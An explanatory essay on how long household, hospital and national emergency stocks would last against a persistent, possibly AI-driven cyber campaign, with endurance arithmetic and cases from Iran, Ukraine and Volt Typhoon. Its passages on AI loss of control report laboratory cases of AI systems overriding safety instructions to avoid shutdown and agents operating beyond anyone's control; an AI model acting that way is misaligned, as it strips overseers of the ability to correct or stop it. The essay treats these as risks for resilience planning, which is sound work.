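# How long emergency buffers last against a persistent AI-driven cyber campaign

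## What emergency buffers are and what a lasting cyber campaign would be

An emergency buffer is a supply or fallback arrangement that keeps people or a service going after normal supply stops. Examples are tinned food in a kitchen cupboard and the diesel generator behind a hospital. Planners mostly size buffers for storms, accidents and equipment failures, which end on their own and leave time to restock. A cyber attacker may keep attacking, or stop and come back. Artificial intelligence makes this problem more pressing because it might take over work that now needs teams of skilled people.

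In a hypothetical town, households hold three days of food and the water works holds four days of generator fuel. On day one, an attacker disables the computers that run the regional electricity supply and the food wholesaler's ordering system. Households eat their stored food and the water works starts its generator. Engineers have both systems running again by the end of day three. The town has coped as its planners intended, but the attacker returns on day ten.

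The shops have had six normal days between the outages, but people also ate on those days. Suppose a household could put aside a quarter of a day's food each normal day, which is its restocking rate. On day ten, the cupboard then holds a day and a half of food, half of what it held at the start. The water works has one day of fuel left unless it has had a delivery. A second three-day outage now leaves people hungry and stops the pumps, although neither outage was longer than the plans allowed for.

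The three days in the town's plan are a stated duration, the period a buffer should cover under a guideline, law or plan. Endurance is how long the buffer would last given actual stocks, use and resupply. Between day one and day ten, the food's endurance halved while its stated duration stayed the same.

### Three kinds of buffer

Stocks of goods such as food, medicines and water-treatment chemicals shrink as people use them, so anyone can count the days left. Backup equipment runs only as long as its fuel and parts last, and a worn component can stop a generator with the tank half full. Plans for working by hand (paper forms at a clinic, or an engineer opening valves on site instead of from a control room) wear out staff but use little stock, so their limits are easy to overlook. A crew that can staff every pumping station around the clock for a weekend may not be able to do so for a month.

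These buffers also depend on one another. The engineers at the valves still need chemicals and diesel, as does every other utility in the region, and ten sites may each count on a delivery from the same depot. Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), warns operators that in a crisis they will compete for fuel, chemicals, vendors and incident responders.

### Why a cyber attack can empty a water tank

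Engineers call the computers that control pumps, breakers and valves operational technology. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *operational technology* covers programmable systems that monitor or control physical devices and processes, from industrial controls to fire control systems. The computer that prints water bills falls outside the definition, but it can still matter a good deal because control systems often rely on the office network for logins, time signals, backups or shared servers, as ASD points out. Losing the office network can therefore stop the pumps even if the attacker never reached them.

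Isolation is the usual defence: staff deliberately cut vital systems off from other networks while the service continues. ASD distinguishes this from physical separation, in which vital systems share no active equipment with the rest. A utility needs the separation first, but it also needs staff who can run the plant with the links cut. Isolation triggers manual processes and interrupts the exchange of data with neighbouring utilities, so it starts to use up the crews' capacity to work by hand. In *CI Fortify* (2025), ASD asks operators to be able to keep vital systems isolated for three months while critical services continue, far longer than the imaginary town's diesel would last.

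### What makes a series of attacks a campaign

*Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, an article in security studies, defines a cyber operation as a set of coordinated actions against a computer or network, and a campaign as a series of coordinated operations that build up to a strategic advantage. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, a public catalogue of known intrusions, defines a campaign more loosely, as intrusion activity over a specific period with common targets and objectives. The word "campaign" doesn't imply a particular length, since the catalogue includes both a ransomware intrusion that took five days and a series of break-ins at US state governments, of unknown purpose, that ran from May 2021 to February 2022.

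A cyber campaign is a series of linked operations by one attacker against many targets or over a long time. It is a lasting campaign if it lasts longer than the buffers, such as stored food, of the people it hits. A two-week campaign would therefore be lasting for a town with less than two weeks of food, but short for a country with months of grain in store.

Persistence takes three forms.

- A sustained attack keeps a disruption going. The water works rebuilds its control computers, the attacker disables them again, and the pumps stay off for a fortnight.
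- A repeated attack comes back after recovery. In the campaign against US state governments, MITRE ATT&CK records, the hacking group APT41 broke back into at least two victims after they had cleaned up.
- A timed attack comes when stocks or repairs are weakest. An intruder with access to the fuel depot's systems holds off until the town's tanks are nearly empty.

An attacker can both repeat an attack and time it. One who returns on day ten is repeating the attack, and is also timing it if they chose that day because household cupboards were half full. ASD describes state-sponsored intruders who place themselves inside infrastructure in advance, ready to cause disruption in a crisis or conflict. This is evidence that attackers prepare to choose their moment, but it does not show that any of them has chosen one based on a town's food stocks.

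*Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* notes that some campaigns last for years, with long intervals between operations, and on day six nobody in the town could tell whether the campaign had paused or ended. The effect of a gap on the buffer depends on how long the gap lasts. MITRE ATT&CK lists attacks on Ukraine's power system in 2015, 2016 and 2022, all by the group it calls Sandworm Team, as three separate campaigns. A historian might call them one campaign, but they are separate events for a household that can refill its cupboard in twelve days, because it would meet each of them with a full stock.

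### A long campaign and a long recovery

Now suppose the attacker strikes the town only once but wrecks a large transformer, and a replacement takes four months to arrive. The town goes without normal power for longer than many campaigns last, but it spends that time recovering from a single short attack.

In a long recovery, repairs last, so engineers can estimate when the power will return, the town can ration towards that date, and neighbouring regions can send food and fuel without an opponent interfering. In a campaign, engineers can't give such a date, because crews may have to restore the same site three times and the supplier of the spare parts may be attacked next. Four extra months of stock would solve the transformer problem, but in a campaign it would be enough only if something else ended the attacks within that time.

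A single strike and a campaign can look identical for days or weeks, and confusing them is harmful. If the town mistakes a campaign for a single strike, it reconnects its systems early and doesn't ration food, so it is exposed when the second wave comes. The opposite mistake leads it to exhaust its crews and ration food after the attacker has gone.

Axios' *The Big One* surveyed seven former officials and security experts, who disagreed about what kind of attack to expect. Former US defence secretary Leon Panetta worried that AI tools would help adversaries cut off electricity and perhaps disable the backup systems too, which would probably make recovery slow. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, since attackers would have little reason to use their best tools on everything at once. Others thought a series of smaller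 attacks could be just as dangerous as one large one. These are informed guesses, with no record of past cases to check them against.

### Campaigns that people direct and campaigns nobody controls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. In an AI-driven campaign, agents would do much of the work of getting into systems and disrupting them. Who controls the agents matters however skilled they are.

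A government or a criminal gang might direct the agents, choose the targets and decide when to stop the campaign, or nobody might be able to stop it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores its instructions for an hour, until an engineer switches it off, does not meet this definition.

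The difference matters because people directing a campaign can decide to stop it, or others can pressure them to. A government can threaten a hostile state with retaliation or offer it a settlement, and police can arrest a gang. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that states know the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. Against a directed campaign, the town's diesel gives diplomats and detectives time to work, as well as engineers. The attackers might decide to stop overnight, even with all their tools intact. If a program's owner has lost control of it, a deal with the owner wouldn't stop the attacks, and police can't arrest the program itself.

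This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Some human attackers live where no police force can reach them, and a victim may not know for weeks whom to threaten. People can also start a campaign that nobody then controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which humans deliberately release highly autonomous systems, and Nakasone raised the possibility that a state that had already broken into another country's food or water systems could accidentally cause an outage by losing control of an agent. Deterrence might have kept that state from ordering an outage, but it would not prevent an accidental one, except perhaps by making the state more careful about using agents in such systems.

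An uncontrolled system also doesn't have to be hostile. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against human attempts to stop it, from accidental loss of control. His accidental cases include groups of agents that compete for resources faster than people can intervene and so deplete something vital, such as an energy supply. He also suggests that strong defences could deter an adversarial system by making it less sure of success. This is conjecture, and even if it is right, deterrence would not help in the accidental cases, where no system is weighing its chances against those defences.

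The remaining option against a system that nobody controls is containment, which means stopping it from acting further, for example by cutting its computing power or network access. Gruetzemacher treats removing the threat as a separate, later step. A contained system may survive in dormant form, so if authorities lift the restrictions too early, they face the same threat again. A buffer therefore has to last until responders have removed the threat or can restore supply with the restrictions still in place. Containment can also cause shortages that force the town to live on its stores. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include shutting down power and production, which he expects to disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people.

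### Decisive time and delay

Minimum service is the reduced level of supply that keeps people alive and public order intact. Time is decisive if, before the buffer runs out, responders both restore minimum service and push the attack rate (the number of sites disabled in a given period) below the repair rate (the number restored). If the attacker disables three sites a day and crews restore two, the region has one fewer working site each day, even if the town's own pumps are running well.

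Delay is time that ends with the buffer spent and the attacker as able to cause harm as before. The town's first three days may have been delay. The lights came back, but the food was gone, and if nobody had found out how the attacker got in, the next attack could take the same route. With the same food and diesel, the town might have gained decisive time if engineers had used those days to isolate the pump controls and investigators had shut the attacker out of the other sites in the region. The size of a buffer does not determine which kind of time it provides. Delay may still be useful, since three days is long enough to move patients out of a hospital.

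### What evidence there is

No AI-driven campaign has yet exhausted a society's buffers. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it, and that agents still reliably failed at longer tasks. They also reported that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so their judgement, now eight months old, needs checking against newer tests. Their judgement also concerns loss of control, and a campaign directed by people would require less of the AI because people can do the planning and sustain the effort.

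There is some evidence that an uncontrolled campaign could happen, but it is even weaker. In a preliminary report covered by the news outlet Rudaw, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control are lacking. It also noted laboratory cases in which AI systems overrode safety instructions to avoid shutdown. These cases show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur outside a laboratory or whether it could last for weeks against people trying to stop it.

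Other kinds of evidence have to stand in for the missing case. Past campaigns by human attackers show how long intruders stay and whether they return, but only at a pace that human staff can sustain. Tests of AI systems, and incidents involving them, show what agents can do, but usually over hours or days and without a population living on its reserves. Arithmetic can give the day on which a stock runs out, but only under an assumed pattern of attack. Expert opinion fills some of the remaining gaps. Experts in the Axios survey tended to think accidental escalation at least as likely as a targeted attack. If they are right, a good share of the danger comes from accidental escalation, where threats and bargaining have the least effect.

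## How long buffers are meant to last, and how long they would

Emergency buffers are meant to last from about three days, for household food, to several months, for a country's grain, medicines and oil. Comparing these durations directly with the length of a cyber campaign is misleading, because planners chose each one with a certain kind of event in mind and some expectation of what would happen when the stock ran out.

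### What governments ask households to store

The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 proposed that people across the EU be able to look after themselves for at least 72 hours, because the first period of an extreme disruption is the most critical. Detailed guidelines followed on 3 November 2026. They create no legal duty and contain no single shopping list, according to Fakti.bg's *Citizens Should Be Prepared to Cope for 72 Hours in a Crisis*, and the Commission expects governments to mobilise help, including deliveries of essential goods, within those three days. The Croatian news report *Europska unija upozorava građane*, from Dalmacija Danas, adds that emergency services may be overloaded at first, so people who can manage alone leave them free to help those who can't.

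The 72 hours is therefore a guess at how long help takes to arrive. The disruption itself may last much longer.

Sweden's civil defence agency, MCF, asks for more. Its *Basics of home preparedness* tells households to plan for at least a week of water, food, communication and heating. The week comes from a government defence decision of 2020, and the agency added "at least" in 2024. MCF's *Prepare for crisis* lists cyber attacks first among the things that can knock out electricity, ahead of floods, forest fires and military conflict, so Swedish planners have considered this kind of event. MCF says nobody can say exactly what happens after a week, but that by then society will have had time to gather its resources and manage the situation as far as possible. That makes the week a judgement about how fast a society can organise itself, whatever caused the crisis.

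Finland keeps to three days of household supplies. *The 72h concept details the level of home preparedness*, from the national rescue association SPEK, uses a long power cut as its example. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Guide on how to prepare for incidents and crises* also covers long internet and banking outages, pandemics and military conflict. Three days of food is not meant to last a family through a war. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *New guide provides instructions on how to prepare for disruptions and crises* gives the same reason for the target as the Commission does, which is that if people cope alone for 72 hours, the authorities can deal with the situation and help those most in need.

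Germany's federal civil protection office, the BBK, asks every household to be able to supply itself for ten days if possible, the longest household figure in this group. It says that even three days' supplies help a great deal. The introduction to its *Vorsorgen für Krisen und Katastrophen* mentions extreme weather, cyber attacks, sabotage and war.

British advice is vaguer. The UK government built its Prepare campaign around flooding, fires and power cuts, and a leaflet from Bishops Lydeard Parish Council (2025) that links to the campaign describes an emergency "lasting a few days". Some local authorities are more definite. Renfrewshire Council, in *Prepare your home for emergencies* (2025), asks for at least three days of essentials. The US government's Ready campaign recommends supplies for "several days". Japan's government asks for at least three days of supplies, and preferably a week,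 to prepare for large earthquakes.

Cash is a newer item on these lists. Dalmacija Danas reports that the EU guidelines recommend keeping some, including small notes and coins, in case electronic payments fail. In 2025, the Dutch central bank recommended 70 euros for each adult and 30 for each child, to cover 72 hours. But cash works as a buffer only while a shop is open, has goods and can take money without its computer system.

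### Backup power and national stocks

Most of the figures for institutions and national stocks are older than the household ones. Regulators occasionally revise them, so they are a better guide to the usual scale of planning than to current law.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has long asked them to plan for 96 hours without support from the surrounding community. A hospital could satisfy this with less than four days of diesel, provided it knew when its supplies would run out and had a plan for closing services or moving patients before then. People often take it to require the full four days of fuel.

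Backup power for phone networks often lasts less time. After Hurricane Katrina, the US telecoms regulator tried to require eight hours at mobile masts and 24 hours at telephone exchanges, but the rule never took effect. California's utilities regulator ordered 72 hours for mobile networks in 2020, though only in areas at high risk of wildfire, where power companies switch off lines in dangerous weather. The US Army asks its bases to be able to supply critical missions with energy and water for 14 days.

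National stocks are meant to last for months. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) must hold oil equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Finland aims to hold at least six months of grain, and its law requires drug companies and others to hold three to ten months of many medicines, depending on the type. Switzerland has private firms keep three to four months of staple foods and roughly three months of important medicines. Australia's cyber agency wants operators to be able to run in isolation for three months, which is close to these national figures, although its target applies to operations rather than stored goods.

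The last column of the table is partly inferred, because few official texts state what should happen when the buffer ends. Where a text doesn't, the entry is based on the kind of event that planners had in mind.

| Buffer | Stated duration | Issued by | Event in view | Expected when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU households | At least 72 hours | European Commission | Any extreme disruption | Public help has arrived |
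| Swedish households | At least 1 week | MCF | Cyber attack, flood, forest fire, war | Society has gathered its resources |
| Finnish households | At least 3 days | SPEK | Long power cut | Authorities have the situation in hand |
| German households | 10 days if possible | BBK | Extreme weather, cyber attack, sabotage, war | Supply or relief resumes |
| UK households | A few days | UK government | Flooding, fire, power cut | Services return |
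| US households | Several days | US Ready campaign | Storm, earthquake and other disasters | Relief workers arrive |
| Japanese households | At least 3 days, preferably 1 week | Japanese government | Large earthquake | Relief arrives from the rest of Japan |
| Dutch household cash | 72 hours | Dutch central bank | Failure of card payments | Card payments return |
| US hospitals | 96 hours (planning period) | Joint Commission | Disaster that cuts off the community | Deliveries resume or patients move out |
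| Californian mobile networks | 72 hours, in high-risk areas | State utilities regulator | Wildfire and planned power cuts | Mains power returns |
| US Army bases | 14 days | US Army | Loss of outside power and water | Outside supply returns |
| Oil | 90 days of net imports | IEA | Interrupted imports | Trade recovers or adapts |
| Finnish grain and medicines | 6 months or more; 3 to 10 months | Finnish government | Interrupted imports or production | Imports or harvests resume |
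| Swiss food and medicines | 3 to 4 months; about 3 months | Swiss government | Interrupted imports | Imports resume |

### What the planners take for granted

Nearly every row is based on a single event, even where planners name war or cyber attack among the causes. The week of food that Swedish households are meant to store, for example, is for the start of a war, after which the state is expected to provide. The stated durations are also for a full store, so they don't show how long supplies would last in a second outage that begins before people have restocked.

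Planners also assume that help will come from places the event hasn't affected. A household waits for the municipality, which waits for the national government, and at each step somebody further away has lorries, fuel and staff to spare. The European Economic and Social Committee's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2026), an opinion from the body that represents employers, unions and civil society in the EU, supports the 72-hour goal but insists that it doesn't relieve states of their duty to protect people. It also calls continuity planning, or planning to keep an organisation working through a crisis, a weak spot in several sectors. That is worrying because the 72-hour goal for households only makes sense if those organisations are working on day four.

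The shorter buffers also run out close together. A family following EU advice needs help after 72 hours. By then a Californian phone mast may be at the end of its backup power, and a hospital that actually holds 96 hours of fuel has a day left. In a local disaster this hardly matters, because relief comes from outside the area. But if the relief workers come from the same blacked-out region, they run short at about the same time as the people they are meant to help.

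The remaining assumption is that restocking starts as soon as the event ends. After a local flood, restocking usually can start then, because the wholesaler's other customers are still buying at their normal rate. After a national outage, every household, hospital and utility wants to refill in the same week, and the wholesaler may also be short of stock.

### How to calculate endurance

Let S be the stock, d the amount people use each day and r the amount that still arrives each day. The stock shrinks by d − r a day, so while r is smaller than d,

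endurance = S / (d − r).

If r equals d, the stock stays level. If r is larger than d, the surplus refills the store, and the restocking rate is that surplus measured in days' worth of use.

If a household has three days of food and gets no deliveries, the food lasts three days. If the shops can still provide half of what the household eats, it lasts six days. At 80 per cent it lasts 15 days, and at 90 per cent it lasts 30. The first deliveries to fail therefore shorten that time the most. A fall from 90 per cent to 50 per cent shortens it by 24 days, while a further fall from 50 per cent to nothing shortens it by only three more.

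It therefore matters whether a given reserve is S or r. Alice Tidey's Euronews report on the EU strategy, *Brussels asks EU citizens to put together a 72-hour emergency kit*, quotes an unnamed senior official who said that some stockpiles are physical and others "virtual, basically agreements with the private sector". Such an agreement is a promise of resupply. It costs much less than a warehouse and works well when one region needs help, but a campaign that disables the supplier's ordering system or lorries reduces r to zero, even if the warehouses are undamaged. A solar panel is also resupply, but it provides power without a working depot or driver.

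An average delivery rate can obscure gaps between deliveries. Suppose a site has a tank that holds 96 hours of fuel, and a tanker brings a full load every 120 hours. On average the site receives 80 per cent of what it burns, so the formula gives 480 hours, or 20 days. But the tank runs dry at hour 96, and the site has no power for a day until the first tanker comes. The formula is a fair guide when deliveries are small and frequent. When they are large and infrequent, planners also have to check that the stock covers the longest wait between loads.

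The 90-day oil rule is a useful test of the formula because it counts imports, not total use. A country that uses 100 units of oil a day, produces 50 and imports 50 would hold a 90-day stock of 4,500 units. If imports stop but its own wells keep producing, d − r is 50 and the stock lasts 90 days. If a campaign also stops the wells, d − r is 100 and the stock lasts 45 days. The rule suits an embargo, which cuts off imports but leaves the country's own industry running. Neither figure allows for refineries or pipelines being out of action, which would make the crude oil last longer only because less of it could be used.

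Demand can have just as large an effect on how long a buffer lasts. A medicine stock equal to three months of normal use lasts six weeks if an emergency doubles the number of patients who need it.

### When help from outside fails

In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, argues that the United States has long benefited from its size because when disaster hits one region, the others send responders and supplies. An attack that used AI could cause crises in many regions at once, leaving communities with little or no outside help. They would then have to rely on themselves as far as they could. Franco recommends local stockpiles of medicine, fuel, food and water, and incentives for people to install generators, solar panels and batteries at home.

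The formula gives a rough idea of the stakes for a hypothetical country of ten equal regions, each storing three days' supply of some essential good. An attack stops normal deliveries to the affected regions. Each unaffected region can spare a tenth of one region's daily use, and the affected regions share the total equally.

| Regions without normal supply | Share of daily use that arrives as aid | Endurance |
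|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30 days |
| 2 | 40% | 5 days |
| 5 | 10% | 3.3 days |
| 10 | 0% | 3 days |

Endurance falls most when a second region is attacked, from 30 days to five. Attacks on more regions can reduce it only a little further. An attack could therefore remove most of the benefit of mutual aid without being nationwide, if neighbours had as little to spare as in this example.

Aid from untouched regions might make the stores last longer. If people in five untouched regions halved their own use and sent what they saved to five stricken regions, the stricken regions would receive half of what they normally use and their stores would last six days. That would be a large sacrifice for about three extra days. The untouched regions might reasonably keep their supplies in case they were attacked next, since they wouldn't know they were safe, as people sending aid after an earthquake do.

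How likely such an attack is remains an open question. Franco offers an argument but no simulation or past case. The best evidence that computer failures can hit distant places at once comes from an accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world within hours. Many organisations recovered in days, but nobody was working against the repairs. The victims also all used the same product. Water works and power stations run a great variety of equipment, much of it old, so an attacker who wanted to stop many of them together would face many separate problems. The disagreement is about whether AI agents could do that separate work cheaply and in parallel. Kevin Mandia, unlike Franco, expects an attack to hit a few targets or a single industry, though that could still be a national problem if the industry were electricity.

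Franco also borrows a military practice called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), in which soldiers keep three fallbacks behind their main means of communication and move down the list as each one fails. In a hospital, this might mean mains power, then a generator, then batteries for the most important equipment, then care by hand. The idea helps only if the fallbacks fail for different reasons, so three generators that rely on the same fuel depot count as one fallback.

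### A hospital with fuel for 96 hours and water for 48

A service can run only until one of its necessary inputs runs out. Suppose a hospital loses both mains power and mains water, and has 96 hours of diesel and 48 hours of stored water. Without water it can't clean instruments, run dialysis or flush toilets, so it can operate for only 48 hours. A manager who reports "four days of backup" based on the diesel supply overstates the hospital's endurance by two days.

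Cutting use stretches a stock. Halving use doubles its life, because S/(d/2) is 2S/d. Here is what the managers could gain from different measures.

| Measure | Fuel lasts | Water lasts | Hospital lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Halve fuel use | 192 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Halve water use | 96 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Halve both | 192 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
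| Halve both, and bring in half of the reduced water use by tanker | 192 hours | 192 hours | 192 hours |

If the hospital saves only fuel, even by darkening half its wards, it still has to close after two days. Saving only water doubles that to four days, and in the last row, adding a water delivery of a quarter of normal use doubles it again, to eight. Each tanker helps more under rationing because it covers a larger share of what people still use.

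How long the water lasts also depends on when rationing starts. If managers halve use from the first hour, the 48-hour stock lasts 96 hours. If they wait a day to see whether the mains come back, the remaining half lasts another 48 hours, for a total of 72. But nobody knows on the first day whether the outage will last six hours or three weeks, and rationing means postponing operations, which harms patients. Waiting is probably the right choice for most power cuts, but it is a bad choice at the start of a campaign.

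Rationing can also extend a buffer only so far. If 60 per cent of the hospital's water goes to uses it can't stop, its 48-hour stock can last at most 80 hours (48 divided by 0.6). Diesel savings are limited too, because a generator at half load usually burns more than half as much fuel as at full load. To make the tank last twice as long, engineers would have to switch off more than half of the equipment.

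Complications at real sites mostly shorten these times. A 96-hour tank that is 70 per cent full when the emergency starts lasts 67 hours. The inputs may also depend on each other. If the pumps that move stored water through the building need the generator, the hospital loses its water when the fuel runs out, however much is left in the cistern. The hospital also needs inputs that aren't in the table, such as oxygen, clean linen and rested nurses, and any of these could run out first.

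### What people have in store

How long a household can last also depends on what supplies it has at home, which may have little to do with official advice. The surveys that officials cite don't measure how long those supplies would last. The European Commission draws on Eurobarometer polls in which 49 per cent of Europeans did not feel well informed about the disaster risks that could affect them in 2024, and 65 per cent said they needed more information to prepare. These figures are about knowledge, and a poorly informed person may still have plenty of food at home. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), the second round of a nationally representative survey, comes closer because it covers what steps, if any, adults have taken to prepare. Repeating it also lets officials follow the trend. But those steps can't be converted into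 a number of days, since someone may have bought a torch and a radio but no extra food.

To measure endurance, a survey would have to record how many days' supply of each essential a household has and take the smallest number. MCF notes that Swedes can often collect a month's supply of a prescription at a time. If patients return to the pharmacy only when the last month's packet is empty, they have 15 days left on average on a randomly chosen day, but one in ten has less than the three days set as a target. For a person who depends on insulin or heart tablets, that medicine then sets the limit, however much food they have at home. DocCheck, a medical news site, expects doctors' surgeries and pharmacies to be the first places people turn to when infrastructure fails, and patients who are about to run out would presumably be among the first to arrive.

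Preparedness also varies with people's economic circumstances, according to the European Economic and Social Committee, which asks for tailored support for vulnerable groups. Storing ten days of supplies takes money and a dry space. MCF advises people who can't manage a week to do what they can, starting with a cheap radio, some extra food and a few bottles of water, and to share more expensive items with neighbours. Averages can therefore be misleading. If half of a town has six days of food and the other half has none, the average is three days, but half the town has no food on the first evening.

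### Four days without power in Berlin

The household figures can be compared with the length of a recent blackout. On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned high-voltage cables in south-west Berlin, cutting off power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. Engineers reconnected the last of them on 7 January, more than four days later. It was the city's longest power cut since the Second World War.

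A household with exactly 72 hours of supplies, the EU minimum, would have run out about a day before the power came back. One that had followed the ten-day advice of Germany's BBK would have had more than half of its food left.

But it was midwinter, and for many people heat was scarcest. Boilers and heating pumps stopped when the power went out, so some residents with enough food for days had to leave home on the first or second night.

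Most of Berlin still had electricity, so those without it could stay with relatives or in hotels, the city could open emergency shelters, and relief workers could bring generators from outside the area. Shops a few streets away stayed open. In the ten-region example, this would be an attack on one region, with the other nine still able to help. The attackers used fire rather than computers, and nobody stopped the engineers from finishing their repairs. The same four-day outage across all of eastern Germany would have left far fewer warm rooms within reach, and the ten days of food would have been much less useful to a family that could not stay in its flat.

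## Human attackers who stayed, came back or chose their moment

Nobody interfered with the repairs in Berlin, but attackers elsewhere have returned to the same target, sometimes many times. Those cases are the nearest thing to evidence on a lasting campaign. Hackers have stayed hidden in vital networks for years, but their attacks on fuel sales in Iran and electricity in Ukraine caused disruptions that lasted from 75 minutes to about 12 days, where the length is known. Bombing has kept a target mostly out of action for almost a year.

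### Years inside American networks

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies believe works for the Chinese state. In February 2024 the US cyber-security agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries issued a joint warning about the group, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (CISA, 2024). The agencies confirmed break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and saw signs that the hackers had kept their access to some of these networks for at least five years.

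The agencies did not attribute any power or water outages to the group. Five years of access to one of these utilities caused no disruption in a nearby town and used up none of its emergency stores.

CISA describes the hackers looking around once inside, going quiet, and returning months or years later to check that their stolen logins still worked. They had to check because staff change passwords and firms replace equipment. The agencies are highly confident that the group is preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis, partly because it stayed quiet when ordinary spies would have been taking information out. This is an inference about intentions, and China denies it. Most of the break-ins were in office networks rather than the systems that run pumps and breakers, but in one confirmed case the hackers had reached a control system and could have moved on to a second.

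Long-held access mainly affects how soon an attack can come. An attacker starting from outside may need a year or two to prepare an outage, while one already inside could act much sooner after deciding to attack. Victims may also misjudge how long the intruder has been there. ASD lists Volt Typhoon as active since 2021, but a foothold that was five years old in early 2024 must date from 2019 or earlier.

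Such a group is hard to evict permanently. Around the start of 2024, the FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of American routers that the hackers had used to hide their traffic. By the end of that year, security researchers had reported that the group was starting to rebuild the network.

### Two attacks on Iran's fuel stations

On 26 October 2021, a cyber attack disrupted all 4,300 of Iran's petrol stations, according to the US Institute of Peace's *Israel-Iran Cyber War, Gas Station Attack*. It disabled the system that lets drivers buy a monthly ration of subsidised fuel with a government card, but the stations still had fuel. An official quoted by EA WorldView (2021) said that by the next day nearly 3,000 stations could sell it without the network, though only at the open price, which was more than double the subsidised one. Iranians queued for hours because subsidised fuel had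 run short, but many of those who could pay full price could still drive.

Only 220 stations were back on the network on 27 October. Crews then reconnected about 1,000 a day, reaching 3,200 by 30 October. The last 1,100 went more slowly. The Times of Israel's *Iran says national fuel network up and running* (2021) reports that Iranian officials announced that every station was connected on 2 November. If so, crews reconnected fewer than 400 of those last stations a day. The New York Times put the full recovery at 12 days, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel, Iran Broaden Cyberwar to Attack Civilian Targets*, and that would lower the rate to under 140 a day.

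The reason was that a technician had to visit every station, according to the fuel company's spokeswoman in Asian Lite's *Iran’s 80% gas stations back in service after a major cyberattack*. The headline's 80 per cent is the share of stations that were working again. Subsidised sales took longer to return.

Iran's petrol stations failed again on 18 December 2023. The oil minister said the attack had disrupted about 70 per cent of them, and later that day he said 1,650 of the 3,800 stations his ministry supervised were working (Reuters, *Iran petrol stations hit by cyberattack, oil minister says*, 2023). Other stations had to run their pumps manually (The Record, *Iran confirms nationwide cyberattack on gas stations*). An official said that a day later almost all stations were selling fuel, but only 40 per cent could take the subsidy cards (IranWire, *Issues Persist at Iran's Gas Stations After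 Hack*).

Recovery was still faster than in 2021, when about 5 per cent of stations were back on the card network after one day. Iran may have learned from the first attack, or the second may have been milder. A hacking group called Predatory Sparrow claimed both attacks, and Iran accused Israel and the United States. In 2023 the group said it had warned the emergency services in advance and deliberately spared some stations. If that is true, the short disruption is a poor guide to what the group could have done.

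The attack was repeated, but only after nearly 26 months, during which drivers had refilled their tanks many times. Neither date had any obvious connection with how much fuel people had. The 2021 attack came a few weeks before the second anniversary of deadly protests over fuel prices, and hacked billboards displayed a message asking Iran's supreme leader where the petrol was. President Ebrahim Raisi said that the aim was to make people angry. In 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, Predatory Sparrow presented its attack as a response to aggression by Iran and its allies. If the attackers chose these moments, they seem to have done so for political reasons.

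### Ukraine's power grid in 2015, 2016 and 2022

On 23 December 2015 the Sandworm hackers, whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, cut power to 230,000 people in western Ukraine. They also tried to slow the repairs by swamping the power companies' phone lines and wiping their computers. The companies' staff went back to operating the switches by hand and restored power within six hours. Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, used interviews and technical reports to reconstruct the attack in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021).

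A household with a torch and some warm clothes could cope with six hours without power. The companies had to rely on their own fallback for far longer, and were still working some equipment by hand more than two months later. If a second attack had come in January, their crews would already have been stretched.

Sandworm came back almost exactly a year later and disabled a substation near Kyiv shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016. The grid operator had learned from the previous year's attack, so it quickly switched to manual control and restored full power in 75 minutes.

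Such an attack could cause an outage longer than 75 minutes. The software was designed to do more than its predecessor, but a basic error by the hackers made part of it useless. One Ukrainian expert told Maschmeyer that they were "just people" who had "screwed it up". The industrial security firm Dragos thought that a coordinated attack of this type on several sites could cause outages of a few days.

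Both attacks came in December, but if Sandworm chose the season for its cold, it took little advantage of it. A government adviser told Maschmeyer that the date of the first attack, just before Christmas, had kept the economic damage small. The second began when most businesses were closed and most of Kyiv was asleep. Another official guessed that it was meant to frighten people.

Sandworm made two more attempts in 2022. In April it tried to use a new version of its 2016 software, which ASD says contained exact settings for the target substation, a sign of long study. Ukrainian officials said they stopped it before it caused an outage. In October the group succeeded in cutting power, on the same day that Russia launched its first mass missile strike on the grid. The security firm Mandiant investigated and found that the hackers may have had access to the control system for up to three months.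 It also found signs that they were ready up to three weeks before they acted, so they may have been waiting for a particular moment. Neither Mandiant nor Ukraine has published how many people lost power or for how long, and the missile strikes that day would make it hard to tell which outages the hackers caused.

The October 2022 attack was therefore plausibly timed, but probably to fit military operations. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Caracas also briefly lost power as US forces arrived in an operation that used cyber effects. In both cases the outage helped, or could have helped, a simultaneous armed attack. Neither case shows hackers waiting for a population's stores to run low.

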